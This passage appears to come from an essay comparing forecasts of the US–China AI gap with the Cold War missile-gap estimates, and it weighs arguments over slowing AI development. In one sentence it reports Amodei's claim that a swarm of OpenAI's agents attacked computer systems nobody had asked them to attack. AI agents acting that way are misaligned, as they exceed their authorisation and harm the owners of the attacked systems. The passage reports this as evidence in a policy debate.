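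Falling share prices, first place on one leaderboard and a shortage of capacity to serve users are weak grounds for revising a forecast of the gap, though they can be evidence about profits, web design or demand. Surprise in the press is also a poor guide, because a release is surprising only relative to a particular forecast. K3's preliminary ECI score, for example, did not surprise anyone who had followed the Chinese trend line.

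### Sputnik and the missile gap

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. RUSI describes the panic that followed in the United States and the founding of NASA the next year. It reserves the term "Sputnik moment" for cases where a rival surpasses American capabilities. R1 did not do so, though commentators applied the term to both R1 and K2.

American intelligence agencies were less surprised by Sputnik than the public was. In March 1957, they had judged in a joint National Intelligence Estimate that the Soviet Union could orbit a satellite that year. The United States launched its own first satellite, Explorer 1, on 31 January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik. Going by launch dates alone, that gap was as short as any that Epoch AI has measured between Chinese and American models.

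The launch still justified a lasting change to forecasts about large rockets. Sputnik 1 weighed about 84 kilograms, while Explorer 1, the first American satellite, weighed about 14. A month after Sputnik 1, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 2, which weighed half a tonne. The United States could not yet match either launch, which was good evidence that Soviet rockets could lift more, and the Soviet Union kept that advantage for years.

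The same rocket could carry a nuclear warhead to America, and here the forecasts went wrong. Analysts had to judge how many intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) the Soviet Union would deploy. In August 1958, an estimate credited it with the capability to have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and 500 in 1961, or 1962 at the latest. Later estimates lowered the figure for 1961:

| Date of the estimate | Soviet ICBMs in 1961 |
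|---|---|
| August 1958 | Up to 500 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers by the middle of the year |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |

Historians usually put the actual number at four, so the August 1958 estimate was more than a hundred times too high, although the event that had caused the alarm was real.

The estimators had extrapolated from what Soviet industry could do with a great effort. The rocket that launched Sputnik was a poor weapon because it took hours to prepare and needed enormous launch sites. Soviet leaders built few and waited for a better missile. Meanwhile, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and Americans had little evidence to contradict him.

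The United States recovered its first usable satellite photographs in August 1960. By September 1961 they had settled the matter, because analysts could count launch sites instead of inferring the number from production capacity. That was too late to affect John F. Kennedy's 1960 campaign, in which he ran on the missile gap, or his March 1961 request that Congress speed up American missile programmes.

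Sputnik was strong evidence that the Soviet Union could lift heavy loads, but weak evidence of how many missiles it would build, which depended on choices, money and factories. Similarly, K3 was strong evidence that Moonshot could train a very good coding model, but weak evidence of how often Chinese companies could do so again, which depends on chips. Estimates of the AI gap should be more accurate than estimates of Soviet missiles were, though, because anyone can test a released model, whereas nobody in Washington could inspect Soviet missile sites in 1958. They should be wrong by months, not by a factor of a hundred.

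### The dispute over how far democracies can slow down

Kennedy used an estimate of Soviet missiles to argue for spending. People now use estimates of the AI gap to argue about how fast American companies should develop AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that they should slow down so that safety work can keep up. His two reasons are that AI has been advancing much faster since the summer, because it increasingly helps to build the next generation, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack.

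Amodei proposes that companies give outside evaluators permanent access, that companies in democracies agree to limit the pace of progress, and that governments then seek agreements with authoritarian states. He argues that companies in democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, because projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would otherwise pull ahead. He thinks a Chinese lead would let China dominate democracies militarily.

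The estimated lead limits how long American companies could slow down without falling behind. Amodei writes that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risks, but the average measured lead is seven months. American companies could not take even one extra year and stay ahead unless the lead grew or China slowed down too. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Amodei believes tighter controls on chips, remote computing and the theft of model weights could widen the lead over the next three to five years. Amodei repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

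The timing of releases alone can change an estimate of how long a lead would last. If American laboratories slowed to half speed while Chinese ones kept their pace, a lead of seven months of progress would last 14 months, because it would shrink by half a month each month. A policymaker who measured the gap on launch day, when it was four months, would expect the lead to last only 8 months, while one who measured it before the launch, when it was ten months, would expect 20.

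The assumption that China would keep its pace is also disputed. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American ones closely. If the leaders slowed, Chinese laboratories would have fewer new models to learn from and fewer proven ideas to copy. In the half-speed example, a follower that also slowed, to three quarters of its former pace, would need 28 months to catch up instead of 14. ChinaTalk concludes that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the lead than many people think.

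tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, accordingly ask what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They separate what China produces itself, with its own chips, talent and data, from what it gets through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other American sources. The published gap combines the two, so it cannot show how Chinese laboratories would do alone. No country has yet run the experiment, which leaves ChinaTalk's figures as informed guesses.

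Qian doubts that any size of lead would settle the argument. People she met on a trip to Washington told her that the United States needed a larger lead before it could comfortably slow down, but nobody could say how large. American policy implied that a larger lead was always better, and she quotes Amodei's wish to keep the lead "as large as possible". If no lead is large enough, the condition for the promised slowdown will never be met.

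Qian therefore calls the problem more psychological than technical. She thinks many Americans are still shocked by R1 and look for a secret Chinese advantage that does not show up in benchmarks. In her view, they mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities and single examples for the whole picture. The missile gap fits this description, since Americans took Khrushchev's boasts and a handful of launches as evidence of a large arsenal.

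Qian's evidence cannot show that fear is the cause, and release timing is a more ordinary possible explanation. Each Chinese launch narrows the gap for a while, but newspapers cover the launch and not the slow widening afterwards. Someone who followed only the headlines would read several times a year that China was catching up, even if they weren't especially anxious.

Even a government that isn't acting out of fear might sensibly plan for a lead shorter than its best estimate if falling behind would be much worse than slowing down too little. How much shorter depends on how bad a Chinese lead would be, which test scores don't measure. The same estimate can support opposite policies. According to 80,000 Hours, David Sacks cited a lead of six to nine months as proof that "every month counts". ChinaTalk used almost the same figure to argue that there was room to slow down.

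### Advantages that benchmarks may miss

Some critics reply that the gap in models is the wrong thing to measure. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop, but does not accept that a lead in models would bring military domination. Drones need minerals, factories, energy, engineers and supply chains as well as software. One country could have the best model while the other used AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Bauschard also cites a warning that Chinese leaders might attack Taiwan or American interests if they believed American companies were close to AGI, which would make a very large lead dangerous.

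Energy is the clearest example. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian answers that industry uses almost two thirds of China's electricity, that China has less per person, and that power is little use for training without advanced chips. Cheap electricity still helps China run less efficient chips. Data is a weaker example, because Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content and companies such as Tencent keep their users' data to themselves.

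There is more evidence for a shift in adoption. Kumari reports that Chinese models can handle about 75% of the engineering tasks tracked by the measurement company Larridin, at around a fifth of the cost of American ones. Chinese open models also accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in 2025, and Airbnb and Siemens are among the companies trying Chinese models. American models keep their advantage on the hardest tasks, where frontier benchmarks concentrate, but that may matter little to a business that needs only the 75% that Chinese models can handle.

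These advantages matter more for forecasting economic and military power than for forecasting which country will have the best model next year. Over a longer period they could also lead to better models, if companies used customers' money and usage data to improve training. RUSI describes two ways in which China could still surpass the United States. If Chinese companies kept integrating cheap, capable models into ordinary business, American policymakers might slowly realise that they had chosen the wrong path. China might also make rapid progress in other approaches to AI, such as brain-inspired designs, which its scientists are exploring with government support. A breakthrough there could suddenly put China ahead, and forecasters would not be able to predict it from the trend lines of today's language models.
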